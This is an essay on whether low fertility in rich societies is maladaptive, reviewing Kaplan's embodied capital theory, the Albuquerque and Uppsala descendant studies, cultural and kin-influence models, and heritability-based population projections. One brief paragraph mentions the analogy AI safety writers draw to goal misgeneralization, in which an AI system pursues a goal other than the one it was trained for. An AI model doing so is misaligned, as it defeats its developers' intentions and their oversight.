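# Is low fertility a maladaptation? Evolutionary explanations of the demographic transition and what they imply for AI

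## Why small families in rich societies puzzle evolutionary theory

The demographic transition is the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones as a society develops. Deaths usually fall first, as sanitation and medicine improve, and the population grows quickly. Births fall later, and growth slows. Demographers track the decline in births using the total fertility rate, the average number of children women would have if they experienced the current birth rate at each age. Where few children die, a rate of about 2.1, called the replacement level, keeps a population constant without migration.

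Fertility fell first in France, at the beginning of the nineteenth century. Most of Europe and North America, along with Australia and New Zealand, followed between 1880 and 1920, according to *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002). Between 1965 and 1985, fertility fell markedly in most of Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, and in parts of sub-Saharan Africa. Over the same years, it fell further in many rich countries, to below replacement.

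The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the global fertility rate at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. According to the Pew Research Center, Africa, at 4.0, is the only region still above replacement; Asia is at 1.9 and Latin America at 1.8. MUFG's *Startling Math of TFR* (2026), a bank's note that uses UN estimates for 2026, lists the twenty largest economies. Only Saudi Arabia (2.27) exceeds 2.1; India is at 1.93, and the lowest rate is 0.76. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argued in August 2026 that humanity is now probably below replacement, as IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026) reported. They put the global replacement rate nearer 2.20 because more children die in poor countries. The UN's central projection is that global fertility will fall below replacement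 in two decades.

The richest people who have ever lived are having the fewest children. If natural selection shaped human behaviour to leave descendants, we would expect people with more food, more money and healthier children to raise more of them.

### Fitness and the price of a child

In this literature, fitness means a person's genetic contribution to later generations, which researchers estimate by counting descendants. Kaplan and Lancaster (2003) write in *An Evolutionary and Ecological Analysis of Human Fertility* that, all else equal, more births mean more fitness. But children need food, time and care, so parents face a quantity-quality trade-off between having more children and investing more in each.

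In the 1940s, the ornithologist David Lack proposed that selection sets the number of eggs in a bird's clutch at the largest brood the parents can feed. He tested this by moving hatchlings between nests to make some broods bigger and others smaller. If Lack was right, the broods left alone should yield the most surviving young. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* (Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2016) reports that results since then have been mixed. In some species the untouched broods do best. In others the enlarged ones do, though sometimes the harm to the parents appears only later. Kestrels with enlarged broods, for example, raise more young that season but are less likely to survive to breed again.

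The biologists Smith and Fretwell gave the trade-off a simple algebra in 1974. Suppose parents have resources $R$ and spend $x$ on each child, so that they can raise $R/x$ children. Suppose also that a child who receives $x$ goes on to leave $f(x)$ descendants. The parents' total is then

$$W = \frac{R}{x}\,f(x),$$

which is largest where $f'(x) = f(x)/x$, that is, where one more unit spent on a child adds exactly as many descendants as the average unit spent so far. Two things follow. Having few children can be the best policy, but only if $f$ keeps climbing steeply, so that heavy spending on a child really does turn into more grandchildren. And $R$ has dropped out of the condition. If $f$ is the same for everyone, rich and poor should spend the same amount per child, and a couple with twice the resources should have twice as many children. Rich societies look wrong on this second count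 as well as on the first.

A behaviour is maladaptive if it yields lower fitness than another behaviour open to the same person in the same environment. One possible cause is mismatch, in which an evolved trait no longer serves fitness because the environment has changed since the trait was selected. A behaviour can also be maladaptive without mismatch, for instance when someone copies a bad idea from a neighbour.

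Three questions are easily confused here. The first is whether having few children raises fitness now, which can be answered by counting descendants. The second is whether the motive that leads people to have small families raised fitness in some earlier environment. It may well have, even if the behaviour it produces today does not. The third is whether people consciously want descendants. This matters much less than one might think, because an animal such as a kestrel may lay the number of eggs that maximises its fitness without any conscious wish for descendants.

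People's family size also doesn't seem to follow their plans very closely. Sear, Lawson and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding variation in human fertility*, note that close to half of pregnancies in Europe and the United States are unplanned, while women in low-fertility countries tend to have fewer children than they say they want. They also warn that the reasons people give for what they did may be explanations they came up with afterwards.

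Selection would not rely on a wish for descendants, because the effect of a choice on fitness may not show for many generations, so no organism can observe it and adjust. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder note that organisms have to follow imperfect proxies. A proxy is something pursued in place of a target because the two went together in the past. The obvious candidates for humans are food, sex and social standing.

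### Status without children

The puzzle first became acute over social status. In pre-industrial societies, the available data consistently show men with more wealth or power having more children, so a drive for status looked like a sound proxy for reproductive success. Vining (1986), in *Social versus reproductive success*, argued that this relationship is reversed in modern urban societies, where people with more wealth, success and measured ability have fewer children. Vining called this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the study of social behaviour as a product of natural selection. An exception was the cohorts who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when fertility was rising. Vining remarked that sociobiologists who wanted a positive relationship tended to cite those cohorts.

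The gradient can be steep for women. Among American women aged 35 to 44 in 1990, Kaplan and Lancaster report an average of 2.77 children for those who had left high school without a diploma, 2.22 for those with a diploma, 1.95 for those with a bachelor's degree and 1.43 for those with a graduate degree.

The evidence for men is less clear. Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, studied a representative sample of French-Canadian men and found no correlation between status and number of children. But status accounted for as much as 62% of the variance in potential fertility, which Pérusse estimated from how often the men had sex. On this reading, the old proxy, status, still leads to more sex, but contraception and monogamy prevent that from leading to more births. Hopcroft (2018), replying to Vining's problem, reported that when men are measured separately,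 those with more wealth and personal income do have more children than poorer men, even in countries with very low fertility. Hopcroft adds that fitness is always relative, so a man with two children may be doing well if his neighbours have one.

That weakens Vining's problem for men, but it does little to resolve the more basic one. A rich man who has two children, more than his neighbours, could in most cases have raised four. Whether his fertility is maladaptive depends on how it compares with what he could have done, which his rank among his neighbours doesn't show.

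In 1998 the anthropologist Monique Borgerhoff Mulder published a review that sorted the proposed explanations into three groups, and Sear and colleagues credit it with setting the agenda for later research. The first explanation is that small families are an adaptive trade-off, because in a competitive environment a few well-equipped children leave more descendants in the long run than many poorly equipped ones. The second is cultural and holds that ideas about family size spread by their own rules, for example because people copy the prestigious or, in the kin influence hypothesis, because they hear less from relatives who would urge them to have children. The third treats low fertility as a by-product of evolved motives that are poorly suited to modern conditions. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan's theory of parental investment broadly belongs to this third group.

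Small families maximise fitness only according to the adaptive account. The other two accounts are compatible with people leaving fewer descendants than they could, so counting descendants can refute the adaptive account but cannot show which of the other two is right.

### How fewer children could mean more descendants

The adaptive account is worth taking seriously because the trade-off it relies on exists in some societies. Among the Gabbra, camel herders of northern Kenya, a groom's family must give livestock to the bride's. The anthropologist Ruth Mace modelled parents' best strategy under this custom and found that having as many children as possible need not maximise long-term fitness, since sons without animals struggle to marry. In rural Ethiopia, a government redistribution of land created something close to an experiment. In families that passed land down, men with more older brothers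 had smaller farms and lower reproductive success. In families that had gone through the redistribution, where sons' land no longer depended on what their parents left them, the number of siblings made little difference.

University fees in modern economies might play the role that camels play in the Gabbra marriage market. Schooling is expensive, good jobs depend on it, and educated parents pass the advantage on. If wealth builds on itself in this way, a small family's lead could grow with each generation. That lead might become a reproductive advantage only in hard times, when poverty or disease stops the poorer lines from reproducing. Several mathematical models show that this can happen in principle.

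Suppose each person in one family line has four children and each person in another has two. After three generations, the founder of the first line has 64 great-grandchildren and the founder of the second has 8. The smaller line would come out ahead only if some disaster killed nearly nine-tenths of the larger line's great-grandchildren and spared all of the smaller line's. This is possible, since famines and epidemics have struck very unequally, but it is unlikely. If the difference in family size were smaller, a smaller disaster would be enough.

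Historical evidence also gives some grounds for doubt. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder reviewed studies of farming populations before the demographic transition and found that child survival tends to be worse in large families. Yet in all but one of these studies, more births meant more surviving children, right up to the largest families. Where siblings competed for inheritance, parents typically favoured some children over others, through rules such as leaving everything to the eldest son, rather than having fewer children.

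### Counting the descendants

Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and their colleagues carried out the first serious test in a rich society. Between July 1990 and July 1993, they approached men who were having their driving-licence photographs taken in Albuquerque, New Mexico. They completed 7,107 short interviews about children, siblings, education and income, and 1,325 long ones about what parents had spent on each child and how the children had fared as adults.

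Kaplan and Lancaster (2000), in *Adaptation and Human Behavior*, reasoned that if higher-quality children fully offset having fewer of them, men with more children would have fewer grandchildren per child, and total grandchildren would be equal on average across family sizes. They found instead that men with more than twelve children had the most grandchildren, whereas the most common family size was two. Children from large families did get less education and earn less, but this did not lead them to have fewer children of their own. In terms of the algebra above, $f(x)$ had gone flat, since spending more on a child raised the child's income but produced no extra grandchildren. Ulrich Mueller reported similar results in 2001 from several other European and American data sets.

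Fathers of thirteen are rare, so that end of the curve is less reliable. A more serious objection is that the Albuquerque study stops at grandchildren, so a defender of the adaptive account can still argue that the benefit appears in later generations.

In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested whether having fewer children increases long-term fitness. They started with nearly all the babies born alive at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, 13,672 people after exclusions, and used population registers to find every descendant born by the end of 2009. They took the size and social class of each baby's family from hospital records and the 1930 census. By 2009, the cohort's children and grandchildren had all been born, and great-grandchildren were still being born.

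Children from small families did better socially. Cohort members from families of seven or more children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation lower, and family incomes about a fifth of a standard deviation lower, than those from families of one or two, after adjustment for class and other circumstances at birth. The benefit of a small family was largest where the parents were already well off, as the adaptive account predicts. It extended to the cohort members' grandchildren but was weaker by then. Parental family size explained 2.0% of the variation in education among cohort members and 0.3% among their grandchildren.

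None of this turned into extra descendants. To measure long-term fitness, the researchers took every living descendant of a cohort member and estimated how many more children that person would have, given their age, sex and existing children, if Swedish birth and death rates stayed as they were in 2009. They multiplied this figure by the share of genes the descendant would have from the cohort member by descent (a half for a child, a quarter for a grandchild, an eighth for a great-grandchild, and so on) and added up the results:

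$$\text{estimated fitness} = \sum_{d} r_d\,v_d,$$

where $r_d$ is the relatedness of descendant $d$ and $v_d$ the expected number of further children. A granddaughter with 1.2 children still to come would count for 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3. A daughter past menopause would count for nothing, since her contribution has already passed to her own children, who appear separately in the sum.

Estimated fitness rose in a straight line with number of children across the whole range, for people from richer and poorer backgrounds alike. If the adaptive account were right, it should have peaked at some moderate family size and then fallen. Cohort members had 1.7 children on average, far fewer than the number that would have maximized their fitness.

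Estimated fitness rose in a straight line with number of children, which counts against an intermediate optimum. The correlation between the two was 0.84, but this is less informative than the shape of the line. Roughly a quarter of the cohort had no children (some of them died young), and anyone without children has a fitness of zero on this measure, which by itself raises the correlation. The straight line does not depend on the projection beyond 2009, because the count of grandchildren, a completed generation, gave the same result.

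In the study, people from families of seven or more children had slightly higher estimated fitness than people from families of one or two, by 0.12 standard deviations, even though more of them had died in childhood. The study also gives Hopcroft some support. Men born into poorer families had fewer children than men born into richer ones, mainly because more of them were childless. But the advantage of a high-class background had disappeared by the next generation.

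The Swedish study covers only one starting generation in one region, as Goodman and colleagues acknowledge, and Sweden has an unusually generous welfare state, which may protect the children of large poor families. They expect having many siblings to reduce children's social success more elsewhere. Whether it would then also reduce their reproductive success is unknown, although the Albuquerque results, from a country with a much less generous welfare state, suggest it would not. People who have many children may also already be healthier or better off, which would hide some of the disadvantages of having them. Splitting the sample by the parents' class only partly addresses this.

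The most important gap for the adaptive account is that the data include no disaster of the kind that might wipe out poor family lines and spare rich ones, because Sweden had no famine and no war on its soil between 1915 and 2009. The fitness measure does not make up for this gap, because it assigns the same number of future children to rich and poor women of the same age and family size. A defender of the adaptive account can still argue that small families are insurance against a catastrophe that has yet to happen, but nothing in these data supports that claim.

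Most of the field has stopped making the bet. Borgerhoff Mulder, who had listed the adaptive account among the live options in 1998, concluded with Lawson in 2016 that modern low fertility is unlikely to maximise fitness, and Sear and colleagues consider the Uppsala study to have resolved the debate. (These are not independent verdicts. Lawson is an author of the Uppsala paper and of both reviews.)

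The few direct tests in high-fertility populations, including work among the Ache, foragers in South America, also found that the women with the most children had the highest fitness. Most women there therefore had fewer children than would have maximized their fitness, so this gap is not peculiar to rich societies. However, hunger, illness and heavy work can limit a forager's births whatever she wants, leaving her no better option. That is much harder to say of a middle-class couple in Uppsala who stopped at two. Their small family looks maladaptive in the strict sense, but whether mismatch is the reason depends on which motives or norms led them to stop.

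Some writers on AI safety see falling fertility as a precedent for AI. They argue that selection "trained" humans for fitness, but humans in a new environment pursue other things, and that an AI system may likewise end up pursuing something other than what its developers trained it for. They call this goal misgeneralization, which occurs when an AI system in new situations competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

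## Evolved motives and changing norms as causes of low fertility

If small families do not maximise fitness, an evolutionary account has to explain why people who could afford more children stop at two. Hillard Kaplan argues that people still have the motives that served foragers well, but that acting on them in a modern economy no longer leads them to have more children. Cultural explanations put more weight on whom people learn from.

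### From food to births

Kaplan treats strength, health, skill and knowledge as embodied capital, a stock that people build up by investing food, time and effort. Humans build it slowly. Foragers live largely on hunted meat and foods they have to dig up or otherwise extract, and learning to get either takes years. People don't reach their peak at getting the hardest foods until their mid-thirties. Kaplan and colleagues report that chimpanzees can feed themselves after about age six, whereas forager children eat more than they bring in until late adolescence or early adulthood, with parents and grandparents making up the shortfall.

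The adults must therefore choose how children spend their time. Children can pick fruit and bring food home today, or practise hunting, which brings home almost nothing now but much more later. Selection would have favoured parents who responded to whichever worked better where they lived, and foragers do seem to adjust. !Kung parents in southern Africa, for instance, consciously weigh the dangers of letting children forage.

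A woman is less likely to conceive while she is breastfeeding or short of food, so a family that produced more food had more babies without anyone planning it. As long as all wealth was food, motives that maximised what a family produced over a lifetime also tended to maximise its fitness.

Societies just entering the market economy offer some support for this link. Kramer, Hackman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Effects of family planning on fertility behaviour across the demographic transition* that births there often rise at first. Water pumps, farm machines and calorie-rich food from shops ease the physical strain on women, so they conceive more easily.

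Extra-somatic wealth (wealth held outside the body, such as land, cattle or money) broke the link because it has no effect on ovulation. People who want their family to prosper can keep accumulating wealth, and nothing ensures that they or their heirs will ever use it to have children.

Investing in each child also became more attractive. As fewer children died, parents could expect to pay for each child's whole childhood, so each birth cost more. Adults lived longer, so they had more years to benefit from schooling, and employers paid more for skill. In 1958, American men with graduate education earned about 2.3 times as much as men with only elementary schooling; by 1990, they earned more than 3.5 times as much. Kaplan and colleagues think the rich cut their fertility first because their children were already more likely to survive and, with educated parents, benefited more from school.

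The same motive can first serve fitness and then work against it. Suppose a couple has 12 units to spend on raising children. They can spend 2 units on each of six children, who will each earn 1 unit as adults, or 4 units on each of three children, who will each earn 2.5. Six children would earn 6 units in total and three would earn 7.5, so parents who want the highest family income will have three.

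If each unit of income yields two grandchildren, as it might where income is food, having three children is also the better choice for fitness, giving 15 grandchildren compared with 12 from having six. Now suppose that every child has two children regardless of income. The parents still choose three because the incomes haven't changed, but they end up with 6 grandchildren when having six children would have given them 12. The grandchild counts from Albuquerque look much more like this second case.

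The example assumes that parents care about income, and Kaplan and colleagues admit that they cannot fully explain why this motive should be strong enough to push births so low. Their best guess is that people evolved to care about social standing. Foragers share meat widely, yet the children of good hunters fare better than others, so selection may have favoured people who cared how they and their children ranked. If parents judge what a child needs by what other children get, one family's spending on tutors or sports leads other families to spend more, with no obvious stopping point. Money also buys so many different things that a family always has little of something.

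If wealth outside the body moves fertility away from the fitness-maximising level, it should have done so among herders and farmers, long before factories and universities. Kaplan and colleagues accept this, and suggest that parents with land or cattle may often have had more children than they wanted, and coped by leaving everything to one heir, marrying late or keeping some children celibate. On this view, today's very small families required effective birth control as well as wealth.

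### Education and delay in the United States

Kaplan and colleagues attribute below-replacement fertility partly to timing. They argue that most people want two children, but those who spend longest in education start late, and some run out of time. Reliable contraception also prevents the accidental third and fourth births that once made up the difference. If they are right, education should delay births more now than it used to.

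Kaplan and colleagues looked for this in the National Survey of Families and Households, which covered 13,007 Americans. The table shows how many years later the median was for people with bachelor's degrees than for people with only high-school diplomas.

| Born | Women: age at marriage | Women: marriage to first birth | Men: age at marriage | Men: marriage to first birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
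| Before 1920 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 1920–1941 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 1942 onwards | 3.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

The lag grew most among people born from 1942 onwards, the generation whose fertility fell below replacement. Late marriage was also associated with childlessness. Among women over 40, 5% of those who had first married or moved in with a partner before 25 were childless, compared with 88% of those who first did so after 40.

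Kaplan and colleagues stress that educated men also delayed having children, and they infer that the earnings women lose by having children cannot be the only cause of low fertility. But the educated men in their Albuquerque data may have waited partly because they married educated women. Among couples there without a child together, more schooling for the wife lowered the chance of a first birth in a given year, even at the same age. The husband's schooling and income made no detectable difference once the analysis included hers.

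The same data show a change that schooling explains less well. After 1962, the odds that a couple with two children would have a third in any given year were about 0.30 times what they had been during the baby boom. The wife's education affected these odds only indirectly, because educated women were older when they had their second child. So couples became much more likely to stop at two, which a new norm could explain as easily as higher costs could.

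The trade-off between number of children and investment was clearer on some measures than on others. Fathers were less likely to help pay for college, and gave less, when a child had more full siblings. But children with more full siblings were no less likely to go to college, after adjustment for the parents' education and the father's income.

Kaplan and colleagues do not present these results as a definitive test, partly because they ran some of the analyses before forming their hypotheses. Hypotheses formed after seeing the results are bound to fit them better than hypotheses formed beforehand. They also lack direct evidence of why people delay. Some of the association may run the other way, since people who have not found a partner may stay in education longer.

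### Learning from people other than parents

Calling low fertility "cultural" explains little by itself. Colleran (2024), in *A Theory of Culture for Evolutionary Demography*, complains that researchers often use culture only as a label, as in "the French fertility decline", which identifies a group without explaining its behaviour. A cultural explanation has to specify who learns what from whom.

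Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the study of cultural evolution in the 1980s, explained how a norm that lowers fertility can spread. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) sets out their argument. Children get their genes only from their parents, so a gene that makes people have fewer children will tend to die out. But people also pick up values from teachers, employers and friends, and a teacher with no children can influence hundreds of pupils. A norm that lowers fertility can therefore spread as long as holding it makes people more likely to end up in positions where others learn from them.

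Modern careers fit this description. Far fewer people can become the chief executive of a company than can become parents, and the competition favours those who put study and work before children. The winners are more visible than everyone else, and people who copy their habits may also copy their small families, perhaps without thinking about family size.

Nobody can find the best family size by trial and error, so copying successful people is usually an easy way to learn what works locally. In pre-industrial societies, where high-status men had more children, copying them would seldom have led people towards small families. This may explain why selection left people open to influence on something so important to fitness.

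The argument is better at explaining how small families spread than how they began. Colleran notes that most of the later mathematical models assume that high-status people already have fewer children. Richerson and Boyd did offer a reason, competition for prestigious positions, but it is close to Kaplan's own suggestion about status.

### The influence of relatives

The kin influence hypothesis, which Lesley Newson and colleagues proposed in 2005 and Newson and Richerson revisited in 2009, is more specific about what changed. It holds that norms favouring children weaken as people hear less from relatives, who encourage reproduction more than others do. If you have children, you help pass on your mother's genes, but not your colleague's. When people move to towns and spend more time in schools and offices, more of what they hear about how to live comes from colleagues.

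In *Influences on Communication about Reproduction*, Newson, Postmes and colleagues (2006) propose that most people, related or not, repeat whatever norms are current, and that these norms build up through ordinary conversation. For example, a couple with a three-bedroom house will stop at two children if they believe that every child needs a bedroom. Such beliefs meet less resistance when fewer of the people talking have a stake in the couple having children, so the explanation does not require friends to argue against having babies.

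An appendix to the 2006 draft turns this into a model. Adults hold either a large-family norm or a small-family norm, and $p$ is the share who hold the large-family one. Each adolescent learns from one parent, whose influence has weight $A$, and one unrelated adult, whose influence has weight $1-A$. People mostly teach the norm they hold. But a parent who holds the small-family norm teaches the large-family one with probability $B_P$, and an unrelated adult who holds the large-family norm teaches the small-family one with probability $B_N$. If we ignore for the moment that people with the large-family norm have more children, the share in the next generation is

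$$p' = p + A\,B_P\,(1-p) - (1-A)\,B_N\,p.$$

The term with $B_P$ is the gain from parents' encouragement, and the term with $B_N$ is the loss from everyone else's lack of it. The share stops changing when the two are equal, at

$$\hat p = \frac{A\,B_P}{A\,B_P + (1-A)\,B_N}.$$

If the two biases are equally strong, this reduces to $\hat p = A$. When parents have 90% of the influence, 90% of adults end up holding the large-family norm. If parents' influence falls to 20%, the share of adults holding the norm eventually falls to 20% too.

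Newson and colleagues conclude that even a weak bias can matter a great deal after a few generations. The size of the bias affects how fast this process runs, but not where it ends. With two equal biases of strength $B$, the gap between $p$ and $A$ shrinks by a fraction $B$ each generation. Suppose $A$ drops from 0.9 to 0.2 and $B$ is 0.05. After five generations, more than a century, 74% of adults would still hold the large-family norm. With a bias of 0.3, the share would fall to 54% in two generations.

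Real declines can be much faster than the first of these. In Matlab, a subdistrict of Bangladesh, births per woman fell from 6.7 to 2.6 between 1966 and 2010, as Naimul Haq reported for SciDev.Net. So either the bias is fairly strong or people revise their norms many times in a lifetime. The model leaves out such revision because each person in it learns a norm only once. Natural selection, which the full model includes, also slows the decline, because people with the large-family norm have more children.

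Newson and colleagues tested whether such a bias exists by having 379 women each read one of 16 scenarios, randomly assigned by a website. In each, a childless woman called Nicola asked Barbara, her mother or an older friend, whether she should have a baby. Nicola was in her early twenties or early thirties. In the easy situations, she was happily married and comfortably off. In the hard one, her husband was dying of a brain tumour. A further story, about a single woman who wanted to raise a child alone, tested the effect of breaking a social norm. Participants wrote Barbara's reply and then said what they themselves thought Nicola should do.

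When the husband was dying, women who had played the mother had about 0.29 times the odds of approving of a pregnancy as women who had played the friend. When raising a child would be easy, they had roughly twice the odds, but this difference was not statistically significant. Newson and colleagues took this pattern as support for a kin bias, since a mother who wants healthy grandchildren should care more than a friend about the timing of a pregnancy.

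This is weak evidence for the hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns what people tell each other, and playing the mother had no significant effect on the advice participants wrote or on whether they told Nicola to go ahead. The one clear effect was that participants playing the mother were less favourable to a birth. For the hypothesis to explain falling fertility, relatives would have to encourage more births overall, and the experiment did not establish that they do.

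### Testing the explanations in the field

*A model comparison approach shows stronger support for economic models of fertility decline* (Shenk, Towner and colleagues, 2013) provides the most direct comparison, using data from Matlab. It compares three kinds of explanation: falling mortality, the economic costs and benefits of investing in oneself and one's children, and the spread of small-family norms. The team interviewed 799 women who had been married for at least five years, according to a Phys.org news report, *Study on human fertility models find those based on economics the most reliable* (2013). They then statistically compared how well the data supported each model. Economic models best explained both the number of children born and the number who survived, although combining explanations also helped.

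This result favours Kaplan, but education makes it hard to interpret. A woman with more schooling can earn more, so children cost her more in lost wages. She has also spent years with teachers and classmates who may have small families or want them. Treating her schooling as an economic variable may therefore attribute some of the effect of culture to economics.

One way to separate the two is to compare whole communities. In *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline*, Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues (2014) studied 1,995 women in 21 villages and one town in rural Poland, where many families still farmed for their own food. If only a woman's own costs and benefits matter, her neighbours' schooling should have little effect on how many children she has. But it predicted her fertility at least as strongly as her own schooling did. One standard deviation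 more education for a woman was associated with 13% fewer children, and one standard deviation more for her community with 18% fewer. After adjustment for individual circumstances, women in the most educated community had a predicted 1.64 children, compared with 3.25 in the least educated.

The economic account could also explain smaller families in educated places, because better schools and jobs there give everyone more reason to invest in fewer children. Colleran and colleagues adjusted for household wealth, farming and involvement in the market. They also reasoned that, on this account, highly educated women should respond most to living in such a place, but they found smaller families where more neighbours had degrees only among less educated women. The study covered only 22 communities and did not follow them over time, so it cannot exclude every economic difference, but it is good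 evidence that neighbours influence family size.

The analysis gives less support to the kin influence hypothesis. Women in more educated communities had more educated friends and contacts, but relatives made up no smaller a share of their close networks, so community education does not seem to lower fertility by making women lose touch with kin. However, the analysis held market involvement constant. Moving into market work is one of the ways people are thought to lose touch with kin, so the hypothesis could still be right about the effect of that move on fertility.

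Evidence from elsewhere suggests that the influence of relatives varies. Kramer and colleagues followed Maya women in a Mexican farming community before and after a paved road reached it in the early 2000s. Among women in their thirties when the road came, those who shared food and work with more adults were slightly more likely to give birth in a given year. Among the youngest women, who were still having children, those who shared with more adults were less likely to give birth. Sharing groups are a better measure of practical help than of advice, but these findings give no reason to expect that close family ties always raise fertility. Colleran also notes that studies find very mixed effects of kin on fertility.

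The Maya study also separates how small families began from how they spread. Women who had finished having children before the road came averaged 6.8 children. The next group averaged 5.9, a drop too small to distinguish from chance, but their families varied much more in size. Schooling and wage work were already lowering the chance of a birth in this group, but sterilisation, the main form of contraception there, was not. Over half the women had the operation, typically after six or seven children. In the following group, which averaged 3.0 children, most women had it earlier, usually after three to five. The sample is small (161 women in all), but in this community contraception did not start the decline.

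Timing may help explain why other field studies disagree. *Evolutionary demography of age at last birth*, a review, reports that in Ethiopia, women's education and the number of children they already had better explained who took up contraception than social transmission did. Colleran suggests that researchers have struggled to find social transmission because they have mostly worked where fertility was only starting to fall. In Poland, where the decline was further along, people had many more small families to copy.

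The two accounts are compatible on most points. *A Synthetic Biosocial Model of Fertility Transition* (Snopkowski and Kaplan, 2014) tested them together on 500 women in San Borja, Bolivia. Women who expected to invest more in each child had fewer children, as Kaplan's theory predicts. The behaviour of other women in their networks also predicted when they started having children and how many they had. A woman may well weigh the benefits and drawbacks of another child while getting her idea of what a child needs from her friends.

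These explanations still make different predictions in some cases. If the return on schooling collapsed, Kaplan's theory implies that parents would invest less in each child and have more children, whereas a small-family norm could persist for some time after the reason for it had gone. The explanations also differ on whether low fertility is a mismatch. Kaplan's theory implies that it is, because the desire to build up a family's wealth evolved when wealth consisted of food. The kin influence hypothesis also implies a mismatch, between a way of learning that evolved among relatives and a society full of strangers. Copying prestigious people is harder to classify because it can lead people astray in any environment, though schools and mass media have given people with few children a far larger audience than they could have had in a foraging band.

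## Will heritable fertility reverse the decline?

In both Albuquerque and Uppsala, people who had more children ended up with more grandchildren. If a tendency towards large families also passes from parents to children, each generation should contain more people who have it, and fertility should eventually rise again. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, by the economists Collins and Page (2019), adds this idea to the method the United Nations uses for its population projections. In their version, fertility in rich countries rises again this century, and the world's population is still growing in 2100.

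### From large families to a higher average

Take three women who have no children, two children and four children. They average two each. But four of the six children grow up in the family of four, so the average child comes from a family of 3.3. In general, if women have $m$ children on average, with variance $V$, the average child comes from a family of

$$m + \frac{V}{m}$$

children. The more unequal family sizes are, the more the next generation comes from the large ones.

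How much of this carries over depends on heritability, which is the share of variation in a trait, in a given population and environment, that is due to genetic differences. Animal breeders write it as $h^2$ (the square is a quirk of notation, and $h^2$ is the heritability itself). They predict the effect of one generation of selection with the breeder's equation,

$$R = h^2 S.$$

$S$ is the trait's average among parents, counting each parent once per child, minus its average in the whole population. $R$ is the resulting change in the next generation's average. For family size, $S$ is the $V/m$ above.

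Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that arises when births happen at random at some average rate. Its variance equals its mean, so $V/m = 1$, and the average child's family has exactly one child more than the average woman's. They set heritability at 0.3, so fertility rises by 0.3 children per generation, or 0.05 in each of the six five-year steps that make up a generation in their projections. At that rate, a country at 1.5 children per woman would be back at 2.1 in two generations, or sixty years.

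The UN's statisticians instead assume that a country's fertility fluctuates around a long-term average once its demographic transition is complete. Collins and Page replaced that assumption with the breeder's equation and kept the rest of the UN's method. These are their median projections for the end of the century.

| | UN-based model | With heritability |
|---|---|---|
| World fertility | 1.82 | 2.21 |
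| European fertility | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North American fertility | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |
| European population | 660 million | 800 million |

Africa's figures hardly change, because most African countries had not yet reached the stage where the new equation applies. Collins and Page estimate a less than 5% chance that world population will stabilise this century.

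The calculation puts no upper limit on fertility. The gain is 0.3 children per generation whether women average one child or five, so ten generations would add three children to the average family. Collins and Page accept that politics or culture might intervene if the population became unsustainable, but their equation doesn't account for this.

The Poisson assumption also matters. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?*, Robert VerBruggen regrets that Collins and Page did not use actual family sizes, but adds that some research finds the Poisson a good fit. The Poisson could fit badly where many couples stop at two, because family sizes would vary less and selection would have a smaller effect. Suppose 20% of women have no children, 20% have one, 40% have two and 20% have three. The average is 1.6 and $V/m$ is only 0.65, so a heritability of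 0.3 would add about 0.2 children per generation.

### How heritable is family size?

Most estimates of heritability come from twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins have more similar numbers of children than fraternal twins do, genes are the likely reason. The simplest estimate of heritability is twice the difference between the correlations in number of children for the two kinds of twins. For example, correlations of 0.35 for identical twins and 0.20 for fraternal twins would give a heritability of 0.3.

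Collins and Page chose a heritability of 0.3 as the middle of a range of published estimates from 0.2 to 0.4. A study of Danish twins from the 1950s attributed slightly more than a quarter of the variation in fertility to genes, and the median estimate from American data was 0.33. Where researchers also measured the effect of siblings' shared home, it was generally smaller than the genetic effect.

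But heritability describes a population at a particular time, and it can change quickly. Collins and Page report that among Danish women born between 1870 and 1910, the heritability of fertility rose from close to zero before the demographic transition to as much as 0.4 or 0.5 during it. It remained substantial among women born between 1953 and 1964.

The near-zero starting point makes sense because selection on fitness uses up genetic variation in fitness, as the biologist Ronald Fisher showed in 1930. Collins and Richards (2013) infer in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* that variation can last only in traits weakly related to fitness. If some genes had reliably led to more children for thousands of years, nearly everyone would have them by now.

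A new environment can then make existing differences between people affect how many children they have. Before contraception, a woman who longed for children and a woman who was indifferent to them might both have had seven. With contraception, the first might have three and the second none. VerBruggen suggests that selection now favours people who consciously want children, since a high sex drive is no longer enough. If so, selection is slowly correcting a mismatch. However, another change in the environment could favour different traits.

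Genomic studies support the claim that genes partly influence fertility. Felix Tropf and colleagues (2015) compared unrelated people and found that those who were more alike genetically also had more similar fertility. This method avoids a possible problem with twin studies, that identical twins may influence each other more than fraternal twins do. In 2016, Nicola Barban and colleagues identified places in the genome associated with age at first birth and number of children. But in the same year, Tropf and colleagues analysed 31,396 people from six countries and found a strong interaction between genes and environment. Collins and Page take this to mean that different genes may affect fertility in different countries. A variant that raises fertility under one set of conditions may therefore have little effect when conditions change.

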